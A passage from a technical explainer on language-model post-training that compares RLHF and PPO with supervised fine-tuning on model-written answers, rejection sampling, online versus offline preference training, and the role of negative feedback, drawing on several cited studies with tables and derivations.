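| PPO, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| PPO, reward model trained on Llama 2's own answers | 64% | 80% |

The last policy wrote at least as many true facts as the SFT model and far fewer false ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet show, the SFT model described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The policy called it a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vaguer but much closer to the truth.

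The comparison didn't include SFT on texts rewritten to match what the model knows, so it doesn't show that long answers require reinforcement learning. The reward models learned from a fact-checker instead of human preferences, so ordinary RLHF could match these gains only to the extent that its labellers check facts too.

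## How far does supervised training on the model's own answers go?

A developer who wants training answers that fit what a model knows can have the model write them. The training can still be ordinary SFT, with no reinforcement learning and no penalty for bad answers. If this gave most of the gain from RLHF, the advantage would come mainly from the data rather than the algorithm.

Training on model-written answers could help for two separate reasons. Their wording may be closer than a person's to what the model being trained already produces, so that it learns more from them. The developer may also have kept only the good answers, in which case the data include a judgement about quality as well as the text.

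### Familiar wording

Researchers measure how familiar an answer is to a model by its perplexity, which is e raised to the average SFT loss per token. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's average uncertainty about each token equals that of a choice between two equally likely options. Training on familiar text changes a model less, because SFT pushes up the target token's raw score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. This factor is 0.1 for a token at 90% and 0.99 for a token at 1%.

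Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on sets of up to 1,000 questions, with either the human answers that came with the questions or new answers from GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both Mistral and Llama 2 assigned much lower perplexity to the model-written answers than to the human ones. The table shows Mistral's accuracy on new questions of the same kind.

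| Training answers | School arithmetic | Algebra | Commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 18.5% | 50.4% |
| Human | 43.4% | 20.6% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 59.7% | 30.2% | 72.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.6% | 27.7% | 71.4% |

In arithmetic, training on the human solutions added 2 points and training on GPT-4's added 18. Llama 2 gained less from the switch to GPT-4's answers, between 2 and 7 points on these tasks.

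The usual explanation is that models spell out more steps than people do. To test it, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 expand the human solutions into detailed steps. For arithmetic, the expanded solutions averaged 315 tokens, compared with 180 for the solutions GPT-4 wrote from scratch. Yet Mistral reached only 50.6% accuracy after training on the expanded ones. In algebra, it reached 22.3% with the expanded solutions and 30.2% with GPT-4's own. So more detail doesn't explain why GPT-4's own solutions worked best. The expanded arithmetic solutions still beat the original human ones by 7 points, so either the detail or GPT-4's wording helped.

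In another experiment, researchers tried to change only the wording. They had GPT-4 paraphrase its own answers, then trained Mistral on either the more familiar or the less familiar versions. In arithmetic, training on the familiar versions (perplexity 2.2) gave 60.0% accuracy, while training on the unfamiliar ones (perplexity 5.6) gave 54.7%. The difference was 7 points in algebra and 2 on the commonsense questions.

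This is decent evidence that familiarity helps, although a paraphrase to which the model assigns low probability may also be a clumsier explanation. But even the unfamiliar versions beat the human arithmetic solutions by 11 points, so familiarity seems to account for only part of GPT-4's advantage. The rest may come from how GPT-4 explains things.

### When the learner writes the answers

In all of these tests, a stronger model wrote the answers. Ren and colleagues also had Mistral write its own, with five attempts at each question. They kept one correct answer at random and dropped any question Mistral never got right. The table compares these answers with human ones and with three hybrids.

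| Training answers for Mistral | School arithmetic | Algebra | Commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 43.4% | 20.6% | 68.0% |
| Mistral's own correct answers | 44.9% | 25.7% | 58.6% |
| Human answers that Mistral rewrote | 51.0% | 19.6% | 69.0% |
| Mistral's answers with GPT-4's corrections | 56.2% | 31.4% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2's answers with GPT-4's corrections | 54.7% | 29.7% | 70.9% |

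Training Mistral on its own correct answers worked better than training it on human answers in algebra, only slightly better in arithmetic, and 9 points worse on the commonsense questions. Those questions are multiple choice, so a model can pick the right option for a bad reason. The researchers found many such cases when they read the answers they had kept.

For the third row, Mistral rewrote the human solutions in its own style. It often introduced mathematical errors, and only 24% of the algebra rewrites still reached the correct answer, which left about 240 training examples. Mistral scored 19.6% when trained on these rewrites and 17.4% when trained on the human solutions to the same questions.

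For the last two rows, GPT-4 corrected a weaker model's answers while changing as little as possible. Mistral learned about as much from its own corrected answers as from GPT-4's own, though the corrected ones were shorter on average. Starting from Llama 2's drafts instead of Mistral's made little difference. So the benefit of familiarity doesn't seem to require on-policy data. Another language model's text may be familiar enough, perhaps because the models were pretrained on much of the same text.

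### Picking the most likely answer

Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, tested familiarity on a much larger scale. They collected answers to about 80,000 problems in programming, mathematics and logic from several large models and filtered them for correctness. For each problem, they then trained the learner on the answers to which it already gave the highest probability. The learner wrote none of these answers. The table gives the average of nine test scores.

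| Learner | Original answers in the dataset | Answers from the largest model | Most likely answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 36.8 | 38.8 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 20.3 | 18.9 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 42.9 | 56.7 |

Every learner did better with the answers that suited it than with answers from the largest model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The Qwen gain over the original answers is doubtful, because two of the nine scores behind the 45.1 are identical to the small Llama model's, which looks like a copying error. On more general assistant data from two open projects, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, training on the most likely answers scored about 2.5 to 4 points higher than training on random ones from the same pool.

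Zhang and colleagues describe ranking answers by the probability of the whole answer, which falls with every additional token. Unless they corrected for length, their method favoured shorter answers as well as more familiar ones.

The same researchers found that models scored lower when trained on their own answers than on the original ones, so familiarity is not the only thing that matters. They had a fine-tuned version of each model write the answers, then trained a fresh copy of the base model on them. The average score fell from 36.8 to 29.4 for the larger Llama model and from 32.7 to 28.4 for Mistral. The researchers think the answers had become too similar to one another. The copy may also have picked up the first model's mistakes.

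### Sample, score, keep, train

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning adds a judgement of each answer. The developer samples n answers to each prompt from the current model, scores them with a reward model, an answer key or a human rater, and then uses SFT to train the model on the best answer to each prompt or on every correct one. The developer can repeat the process with the new model. Lambert calls this one of the most widely used and least documented methods in preference training. Published versions include expert iteration, RAFT and ReST.

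The best of 16 answers lies, on average, at about the 94th percentile of what the model already writes. All the answers that the model might write to a prompt can be ranked by score on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, where each answer takes up a share of the scale equal to its probability. A random answer is then equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. Sixteen random answers divide the scale into 17 gaps with the same average length, so the highest lies on average at 16/17, or about 0.94.

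The same picture gives the distance from the original model. The best of n answers lies below rank u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Picking the best therefore multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. With n = 16, the top answer becomes 16 times as likely, and an answer in the middle becomes about 2,000 times less likely. The KL divergence from the original model is the average logarithm of this factor over the kept answers:

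KL(best-of-n ‖ original) = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

because E[log u] is −1/n for the highest of n points. For n = 16 this is ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It is an upper limit, because a model that writes the same answer several times gives the scorer less to choose from.

| Answers sampled | Average percentile of the best | Largest possible KL divergence |
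|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67th | 0.19 |
| 4 | 80th | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94th | 1.84 |
| 256 | 99.6th | 4.55 |
| 1,024 | 99.9th | 5.93 |

Repeating the process reduces the number of samples needed for selection. If SFT copied the kept answers perfectly, each answer in the second round would already be as good as the best of 16 from the original model. The best of 16 second-round answers would then be as good as the best of 256 from the original model, but would take 32 samples per prompt over the two rounds instead of 256.

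In practice, SFT doesn't copy its training answers perfectly. The percentiles also depend on the reward model's accuracy, so an answer at the 99.9th percentile may rank that high because the reward model scored it wrongly.

### The same reward model, used two ways

To find out how much of the gain from RLHF can be recovered by selection, an experimenter has to give both methods the same feedback. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) did this with LLaMA 7B, an early Meta model, in *AlpacaFarm*. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 demonstrations and had crowdworkers choose between pairs of its answers to another 10,000 instructions. From these choices they trained one reward model, which they used for PPO, best-of-n sampling and one kind of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Crowdworkers compared each method's answers to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003.

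| Method | Win rate against text-davinci-003 | Share of PPO's gain over SFT |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44.3% | – |
| SFT, then more SFT on the best sampled answers | 45.7% | 13% |
| SFT, with the best of 1,024 answers at each use | 50.7% | 59% |
| SFT, then PPO | 55.1% | 100% |

Picking the best answer each time the model was used worked fairly well, but training the model on the best answers kept little of the benefit. The 1.4-point gain in the second row could easily be due to chance, since each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points. In a parallel experiment, language models replaced the crowdworkers in both training and judging, and the same kind of fine-tuning recovered about half of PPO's gain. How much of PPO's gain this fine-tuning can recover is therefore uncertain, but PPO did better in both experiments.

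With human feedback, the best of only 16 answers also won about 51% of the time. Sampling the other 1,008 answers raised the chosen answer from about the 94th percentile to the 99.9th in the reward model's ranking, but people didn't like it any better.

Dubois and colleagues also tried plain SFT on the answer that the crowdworkers preferred in each pair. The model's win rate fell to 37.9%. Taking the better of two answers is weak selection, since the chosen answer is on average at the 67th percentile at best, but that doesn't explain why the model got worse. More demonstrations didn't help either. A model trained on all 52,000 won 40.7% of the time.

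These figures have two problems as a measure of RLHF against human imitation. The demonstrations came from GPT-3.5, so the SFT model never learned from human answers. The answers also got much longer, averaging 278 characters for SFT, 570 for the best of 16, and even more for PPO. The crowdworkers preferred longer answers, so some of the gains for both methods probably come from length.

### A version that matched PPO

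*SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023), by contrast, found that training on selected answers did as well as PPO or better. Its method samples 16 answers, takes one training step on the best, and then samples again, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. All the models compared began as LLaMA 7B, and both methods used the same reward model. A second reward model, trained on different prompts, scored the results. SuperHF was clearly ahead when it started from a model that had already been through SFT.

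The comparison may be unfair to PPO, even though the team spent months and hundreds of runs tuning it. In one set of trials with different settings, only 15% of the PPO runs raised the reward, compared with 85% of the SuperHF runs. When training started from the pretrained model, PPO hardly improved the reward. These results are good evidence that SuperHF is easier to use, but weaker evidence about what a well-tuned PPO could do. SuperHF took about six times as long to train as PPO.

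GPT-4, not people, judged the answers, and it gave SuperHF the highest overall rating of eight models. But its preferences were circular. It preferred SuperHF to Alpaca, a model trained on GPT-3.5's answers, Alpaca to a model trained on the preferred answers from human comparisons, and that model to SuperHF.

Several differences could explain why selection matched PPO here but fell well short of it in AlpacaFarm. SuperHF samples from the updated model after every step, whereas the AlpacaFarm version picked all its answers before training. The experiments also judged answers differently, and a method that raises reward-model scores doesn't necessarily produce answers people prefer. Both experiments indicate that a reward model plus repeated sampling provides much of what PPO uses, and that ordinary SFT can exploit at least some of it.

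### Model solutions against human solutions

The comparison with human demonstrations is cleaner on problems with checkable answers. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) had Google's PaLM 2 models write 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 64 to each of about 2,300 programming problems. They kept up to ten correct solutions per problem, fine-tuned the original model on them, and used the new model to write the next batch. They called the method ReST-EM. ReST stands for reinforced self-training, and EM for expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure that alternates between the same two kinds of step.

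Accuracy on new problems rose by about 6 points in both subjects, which was substantially better than SFT on human solutions, especially for the largest model. But the human data had only one solution per problem, while the model-generated data had several.

The researchers therefore ran a matched test on about 5,000 mathematics problems that the model had solved at least once. One training set had the human solution to each problem, and the other had one correct model solution, picked at random. Training on the model solutions still gave better results.

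The human solutions in this matched test were also correct, so the answer key can't have made the model's solutions more correct than the human ones. Singh and colleagues suggest that the model's solutions were closer to what it would naturally write, which is the familiarity effect again. As with Mistral, the solutions didn't have to come from the model being trained. A smaller PaLM 2 model also learned more from the larger model's solutions than from human ones, and with several of the larger model's solutions per problem, it did better than with its own.

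Repeating the process had mixed results. In mathematics, three rounds brought the largest model to 41.9%, while a single round with three times as many samples brought it to 40.3%. That difference is small enough to be noise, since in one case training on 4,000 problems did slightly worse than training on 2,000. In programming, most of the gain came in the first round, and the second made the model worse. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, so the model was probably overfitting to a small set of problems.

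### Selection against newer reinforcement learning

GRPO, a common method for reinforcement learning on correct answers, samples a group of answers to each prompt and weights each one by how far its score is above or below the group's average. If the answers are all wrong or all right, every weight is zero and the prompt has no effect.

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares GRPO with RAFT, a form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning that trains only on answers with a positive reward. RAFT matched or beat PPO and a repeated form of DPO. In tests that removed one component at a time, GRPO's main benefit came from ignoring prompts whose answers were all right or all wrong, especially those whose answers were all wrong. RAFT ignores the all-wrong prompts automatically because they have no correct answers to train on, so it isn't surprising that it came close to GRPO.

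A newer comparison favours reinforcement learning more clearly. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning by training Qwen3-4B-Base on a counting task, using the same prompts and automatic check for both. GRPO scored 10.9 points higher on a curated set of prompts that the model could sometimes solve, 8.4 points higher on easy prompts, and 9.2 points higher on prompts of mixed difficulty.

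Chaudhry avoided the main weakness of the SuperHF comparison by putting more tuning into the method he expected readers to doubt than into its rival. He gave rejection-sampling fine-tuning 27 tuning runs and ran GRPO with another team's published settings unchanged. He also registered his hypotheses before training. Still, he tested only one artificial task and one small model, with three runs for each condition. Like the RAFT comparison, his experiment involved no human feedback, so it can't be used to estimate the share of RLHF's gain that selection would recover.

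### What filtering can't do

Training a model on its own unfiltered answers adds no outside information, so on average it changes nothing. In practice, though, the model loses variety. If it gives a good but unusual answer 1% of the time, a sample of 100 answers will miss it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%. A model trained on that sample may stop giving the answer, and later rounds of unfiltered training would then have no examples of it to learn from.

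A filter adds information, but it can only choose among the answers the model produces. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) notes that a model may need a great many samples to produce one worth keeping on a very hard problem. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, 16 samples contain no correct answer in 85% of cases, and the developer needs about 100 samples on average to find one. Easy problems supply plenty of correct answers, and Singh and colleagues set their limit of ten solutions per problem partly to stop those problems from dominating the data.

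Reinforcement learning has the same limit. A human demonstration can contain a solution that the model would never have found, which gives imitation an advantage over both methods, at least where the model can follow the solution.

Filtering can also reduce variety, but how much depends on how the answers are scored. Suppose a model solves a problem by one correct method 30% of the time and by another 10% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. Keeping every correct answer changes the shares to 75% and 25%, so both methods become more common. If instead a reward model scores the rarer method highest and the developer keeps the best of 16 answers, that method is kept whenever it appears among the 16, which happens 81% of the time. After a second round, it would be kept almost every time.

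The experiments fit this distinction. ReST-EM used a right-or-wrong score, and the fine-tuned model was more likely than the original to get at least one correct answer in k attempts, for every k tested. The improvement was usually largest for a single attempt, so extra attempts helped less than before. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts gave the fine-tuned model 48.8% accuracy, compared with 44.0% for the original. SuperHF used a graded score, and without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the trained model gave very similar replies to different prompts. With the penalty, it kept nearly all of its original variety and lost only a little reward.

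### Who writes SFT answers in 2026?

In 2022, human writers were the main source of good demonstrations. Lambert says that model-written answers have since "largely won" for SFT, because stronger models now write better answers than most people can produce in large numbers. He makes an exception for some of the hardest reasoning problems. He dates the change to models about as capable as GPT-4, because earlier ones such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were too unreliable to write or check training data on their own.

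Public datasets have grown much larger as a result. Alpaca, from 2023, had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens. Tülu 3 has about 500 million tokens, and OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 collection of worked reasoning, has about 10 billion.

Researchers worried that models trained on model-written text would get worse with each generation, as rare facts disappeared and small errors accumulated. Lambert links this decline mostly to repetitive, unfiltered answers from a single model. Developers largely avoid it by filtering strictly, removing duplicates, and mixing in human text and answers from different models.

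Most of these answers come from stronger models that have usually had preference training themselves, so a current SFT model is a poor proxy for one trained only to imitate people.

People are still more involved in judging answers than in writing them. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while a model's comparison costs less than a cent. Academic studies find that the model's comparisons work about as well, but the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

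## Must the answers be fresh, and do the bad ones matter?

Training a model on its own best answers often recovers only part of the gain from reinforcement learning, even when both methods use the same judge. The rest could come from using fresher answers or from making bad answers less likely, and researchers can test each separately.

### The same loss on stored and fresh answers

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline preference training using the same loss for both. The loss, like DPO's, widens the gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected answers, but its target is a gap of fixed size.

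An 11-billion-parameter model stood in for the human judge. It labelled a fixed collection of answer pairs and later judged which policy produced better answers. The offline policy learned from that collection. The online policy generated two new answers to each prompt, and a preference model (a reward model that takes both answers as input together) picked the better one. The preference model had been trained on the same collection, so the online policy had no extra information about the judge's preferences. The policies and the preference model had 770 million parameters each.

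Training moves a policy away from the SFT model, so Tang and colleagues compared online and offline policies at the same KL divergence from it. They used four datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. Online training generally gave better answers at the same divergence, and its best policies beat the best offline ones on all four datasets. The lead was larger on summaries and helpfulness than on the other two.

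Poor tuning is unlikely to explain why the offline method did worse, since the team tried many settings for it and only one for the online method. Unfamiliar text is also an unlikely explanation, because the SFT model had trained on all the answers in the collections, so they were close to what the policy wrote at the start.

### Explanations that failed

An online policy trains on many more answers than a fixed collection contains, so its advantage might come from variety. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order repeats the online run exactly. When they shuffled the pairs, the new policy trained on the same answers, but most no longer matched what it would write at that point in training. This policy did little better than one trained on the ordinary fixed collection, except on Chatbot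 Arena, where it came much closer to the online policy. So on most of the datasets, the order of the answers mattered as well as their content.

The stored answers might also have been too poor, so the team had a fully trained online policy write both answers in every pair. Offline training on these much better answers produced a policy only slightly better than the SFT model and far worse than the one that had written them.

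The loss depends only on how likely the two answers are relative to each other, so it stays the same if both become ten times as likely. The policy can therefore learn which of two excellent answers is better without learning to write either. Offline training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the SFT model, the policy's starting point.

Tang and colleagues also checked whether the offline policy had failed to learn the judge's preferences. They treated each policy as a judge that chose whichever answer's probability had risen more since SFT. The offline policies agreed with the labels on 60–70% of the stored pairs, while the online policies did no better than guessing. The online policies still wrote better answers, so a policy that ranks answers more accurately doesn't necessarily write better ones.

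The offline policies reached this accuracy by lowering the probability of the chosen answers during training and lowering that of the rejected answers even more. This reduces the loss, but the probability taken from both has to go to answers that aren't in the collection.

The gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly as policies grew to 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. When the team changed the loss to SFT on only the better answer in each pair, online training still beat offline training on two of three datasets, but the shuffled pairs now worked about as well as the online run. The timing of the pairs seems to matter most when training also makes the rejected answers less likely.

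The models were small by today's standards, and a model judged their outputs, but the experiment is still strong evidence that fresh samples can help without any new human feedback. Swamy and colleagues ask how this is possible, since sampling adds no information about what people want.

### What stored comparisons leave open

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) explains mathematically where the lost probability can go. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. The reference model writes A and B equally often and never writes C, so the stored comparisons contain only A and B. People prefer A.

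| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Trained policy 1 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Trained policy 2 | 30% | 10% | 60% |

DPO gives the two trained policies the same loss because both make A three times as likely as B, and the loss measures only that ratio. Policy 2 would write C most of the time, and C could be nonsense without changing the loss.

Online training would catch this quickly. Policy 2 writes C in 60% of its samples, so the reward model scores C, and the KL penalty increases because the reference model would never have written it. The offline loss also includes the reference model, but it compares the two models only on stored answers.

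Song and colleagues prove that the problem remains even if DPO learns the actual scores of A and B almost perfectly, not just the difference between them. A small error is enough to leave some probability for C. The KL divergence from the reference model is then infinite, because the reference model gives C a probability of zero.

No real language model gives any answer a probability of exactly zero, so the infinite penalty arises only in the simplified example. But there are so many possible answers that a stored collection leaves out nearly all of them, including many that the reference model would write only once in a billion attempts. The offline loss does not directly constrain how likely the trained model is to write these missing answers.

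In general, DPO has a guarantee only if the reference model gives a reasonable probability to every answer that any possible policy might favour. Song and colleagues call this kind of condition coverage. Online RLHF needs coverage only for policies close to the reference model, because its KL penalty keeps the policy there. If the reward model's scores always lie between −R and R, the best policy's KL divergence from the reference model can't exceed 2R/β, because beyond that the penalty would exceed any possible gain in reward. This limit would not hold if the reward model gave C an enormous score.

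A method called HyPO tests part of the explanation. It runs DPO on stored pairs and also samples fresh answers, but it doesn't score them and uses them only to compute the KL penalty. Song and colleagues trained two sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
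| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

Fresh answers therefore helped even without being judged, because they stopped the policy from drifting. They didn't provide the whole benefit of online training, since HyPO's win rates were still below PPO's. In a test with Llama 3, DPO lowered the score on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09.

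Coverage could still explain the result of Tang and colleagues' shuffling experiment, even though the shuffled policy had all the answers from the online run. Those answers cover the places where the first policy drifted. A second policy trained on them in a different order can drift somewhere else, where it has no comparisons to correct it.

Drifting away from the stored answers can help. If people preferred the shorter summary in every pair, a policy might learn to write summaries shorter than any stored one, and people might like those best. Song and colleagues give an example in which DPO makes both stored answers less likely and correctly moves the probability to a better third one. This works because the model represents answers by their shared features. If it treated each answer as unrelated to the others, nothing would direct the probability towards a good one.

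### It depends where the good answers are

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) varied freshness and the use of bad answers separately in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. In some of their tasks, the true score depended only on an answer's length, so they could control how far the best answers were from what the reference model usually wrote.

In the freshness experiment, the policy wrote between 64 and 256 answers at a time, and each update used 64 of them. With 64 answers, every update used fresh ones, while with 256, the last of the four updates used answers written three updates earlier. A separate experiment tested the value of bad answers by comparing offline DPO with SFT on the chosen answer alone, so that neither method had fresh samples.

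| Best answer | Comparisons used in training | Fresher samples | Pushing down bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| As short as possible | Typical answers | Helped | Helped |
| Average length, about 200 tokens | Typical answers | Made little difference | Made little difference |
| As short as possible | Mostly very short answers | Helped, with larger gaps in the learned score | Helped |

Using fresh answers and training against bad ones both helped when the policy had to change a lot, but made little difference when the reference model already wrote the best kind of answer. In the first and third tasks, DPO on fresh samples, which combines the two, did better than either alone, so their benefits partly add up.

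The pattern held in more realistic tests, though reward models rather than people scored the answers. On AlpacaFarm's instructions, fresher samples gave higher scores for two online methods. Offline DPO improved on the reference model much more than SFT on the chosen answers did, both on AlpacaFarm and on a larger dataset with answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models.

Labellers tend to prefer answers much longer than those in the human data. As Tajwar and colleagues point out, this means the reference model seldom produces the best-scoring answers, so ordinary RLHF should benefit both from using fresh answers and from learning from bad ones. Some of that benefit may again be due to length alone.

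Their account also helps explain the earlier finding that feedback adds little after SFT on GPT-4's answers when GPT-4 is also the judge. A model trained to imitate GPT-4 already writes roughly the kind of answers that GPT-4 rates highly, so feedback has little room to improve its scores.

### How often must the model write new answers?

Sampling answers takes a lot of compute, so developers would like to use each batch for as long as possible. Tang and colleagues found that shuffling the answers slightly did no harm, and that quality fell only when the answers were moved further from their original positions. Training apparently still works with answers from a slightly older policy.

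In Tajwar and colleagues' shortest-answer task, PPO did about as well with eight updates on the same answers as with one. A simpler method, SFT on the best of several samples, improved with two updates per batch but got worse with many more. PPO mostly stops learning from an answer once the model has moved too far from the version that generated it. SFT has no such safeguard, so it keeps pulling the model back towards its old answers.

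A newer experiment suggests much less tolerance. In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models to solve mathematics problems with fewer tokens. They used rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The model wrote new solutions for every training step, and they kept only those that were correct and no longer than 3,500 tokens.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average tokens before | Average tokens after |
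|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 59.0% | 59.9% | 10,178 | 2,186 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.3% | 72.8% | 8,199 | 2,454 |

The researchers then trained the 7-billion-parameter model on solutions that were renewed less often. They used eight samples per problem, the same filter and the same number of problems, but the model wrote all the solutions for 50 steps in advance. It trained on each set once before writing the next, for seven sets in total, the equivalent of 350 steps. Renewing the solutions every 50 steps shortened them only modestly and reduced accuracy substantially, whereas renewing them at every step shortened them quickly and preserved accuracy.

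This is a clean test of refreshing the answers more often, because their source, the filter and the loss were the same. The difference is surprisingly large given that the less frequent version wasn't fully offline either. But the comparison covers one model on one set of problems, and the task was to shorten reasoning, not to hold a conversation. A program could check both correctness and length. The model also had to cut its solutions by about 70%, a large change, and Tajwar and colleagues' results suggest that freshness matters most when a model has to change a lot. A chatbot that needs only a small change in tone might tolerate much older answers.

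### What a learner gains from asking

Before Goldberg heard Schulman's argument about invented facts, his own reason for using reinforcement learning was that it allows negative feedback. He argued that in supervised learning the model only learns that certain answers are right, so a careless or hostile teacher can mislead it by leaving out important examples.

Suppose a teacher wants to convey the rule "even numbers" and shows 4, 8 and 20. These examples fit "even numbers", but also "multiples of four" and "all numbers". A learner that has settled on "all numbers" will never see an example that contradicts it, however many even numbers the teacher shows. If the learner can ask about 7 and hear "no", it can reject that rule. It can also ask about 6 and learn that "multiples of four" is too narrow. The teacher can no longer mislead it by leaving things out, as long as the answers are truthful.

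A chatbot trained only on demonstrations might learn to open every answer with a compliment, because the writers happened to open that way and the data included no misplaced compliments. Under RLHF, it would write an answer with a misplaced compliment and get a low score.

The contrast is weaker for language models than for the learner in the example, because SFT also lowers the probability of answers that nobody demonstrated. But it does so whether those answers are good or bad.

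In Goldberg's argument, the learner benefits because it chooses what to ask, and it asks about what it currently believes. A stored list of wrong numbers might not include 7. The argument therefore supports giving feedback on the model's own current answers, good or bad, more strongly than it supports adding stored bad answers to a dataset.

### How good answers can carry the whole signal

Despite this argument, reinforcement learning can in principle do without bad answers. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The policy's average score on a prompt is

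J = Σ π(y) · r(y), summed over all answers y

To improve it, training follows the gradient, the direction in weight space that raises J fastest. Since ∇π(y) = π(y) · ∇log π(y), the gradient is

∇J = Σ π(y) · r(y) · ∇log π(y) = E[r(y) · ∇log π(y)], with y drawn from π

Wrong answers have r = 0 and drop out. If the policy is right with probability p, what remains is

∇J = p · E[∇log π(y) | y is right]

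The second factor is the direction that SFT would follow on the model's own correct answers. Zhao and colleagues reach the same conclusion by starting from GRPO and removing its KL penalty, its rescaling of scores and its baseline. Without these parts, and with scores of 0 and 1, reinforcement learning imitates correct answers that the current policy wrote. The factor p only gives more influence to prompts the model often gets right.

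In practice most methods subtract a baseline b, usually an average score, so that wrong answers get a negative weight. This adds the following term to the gradient:

−b · E[∇log π(y)] = −b · Σ π(y) · ∇log π(y) = −b · ∇Σ π(y) = −b · ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to one, and the gradient of a constant is zero. So on average, giving wrong answers a negative weight doesn't change the direction of training at all. Making the right answers more likely and making the wrong ones less likely are two descriptions of the same change. (If b is the average over the same n samples, the gradient shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/n but keeps its direction.)

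### When the bad answers still help

The identity describes an average over all the answers the current policy might write, but real training uses only a few samples. As an example, consider a model that is right 25% of the time and has one adjustable number, the raw score of the right answer. The table shows how much one sampled answer would change this number, up to a constant.

| | If the sample is right | If the sample is wrong | Average | Standard deviation |
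|---|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 0.75 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.32 |
| Baseline of 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.22 |

The average change is the same in both rows, but the baseline makes the individual changes vary less. Without it, training would need 2.25 times as many samples for the same precision. Here, using the wrong answers means training needs fewer samples, but it doesn't change the average direction of training.

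The baseline term is zero only while the answers come from the current policy. After the first update on a batch, any reused answers come from an older version of the policy, and training only on the good ones partly pulls the policy back towards that version. Subtracting a baseline works against this pull, but it can go too far because the log-probability of a bad answer has no lower limit. Methods that reuse answers therefore need a safeguard like PPO's.

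With a fixed set of comparisons, the answers may never match the current policy, and the identity gives no reason to leave out the bad ones. A chosen and a rejected answer to the same prompt often share most of their content and wording. Tajwar and colleagues found that SFT on the chosen answers also made the rejected ones more likely and hardly widened the gap between them, while DPO did widen it. In a simple artificial task, they also took ordinary training on the best of several samples and added a term that made rejected answers less likely. This change alone closed most of the distance to a DPO-like method, so the advantage probably came from using the bad answers rather than from some other feature of the loss.

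Making one answer less likely must make at least one other answer more likely. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30%, and has a separate raw score for each. One large training step against the third answer lowers it to 11%. The first answer, which was already the most likely, rises to 81%, and the second falls slightly, to 8%. Tajwar and colleagues prove a related result for losses like DPO's.

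So negative feedback works well if the most likely of the remaining answers is good. If only the second answer is right, punishing the third makes the second a little less likely, and training can't correct the mistake until the model gives the first answer in a sample. That is very likely with fresh sampling, since the model gives the first answer most of the time, but it might never happen with stored answers.

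Some bad answers are also more useful for training than others. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites Hamdan and Yuret (2025), who found that near misses provide a much stronger signal than random wrong answers. One reason could be that a random wrong answer is usually very unlikely already. If an answer has a probability of 0.1%, pushing it down frees at most 0.1% for better ones. The 2026 paper proposes training a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning, then using them to train the main model. A model's own fresh mistakes tend to be answers it was fairly likely to give, which may be part of their value.

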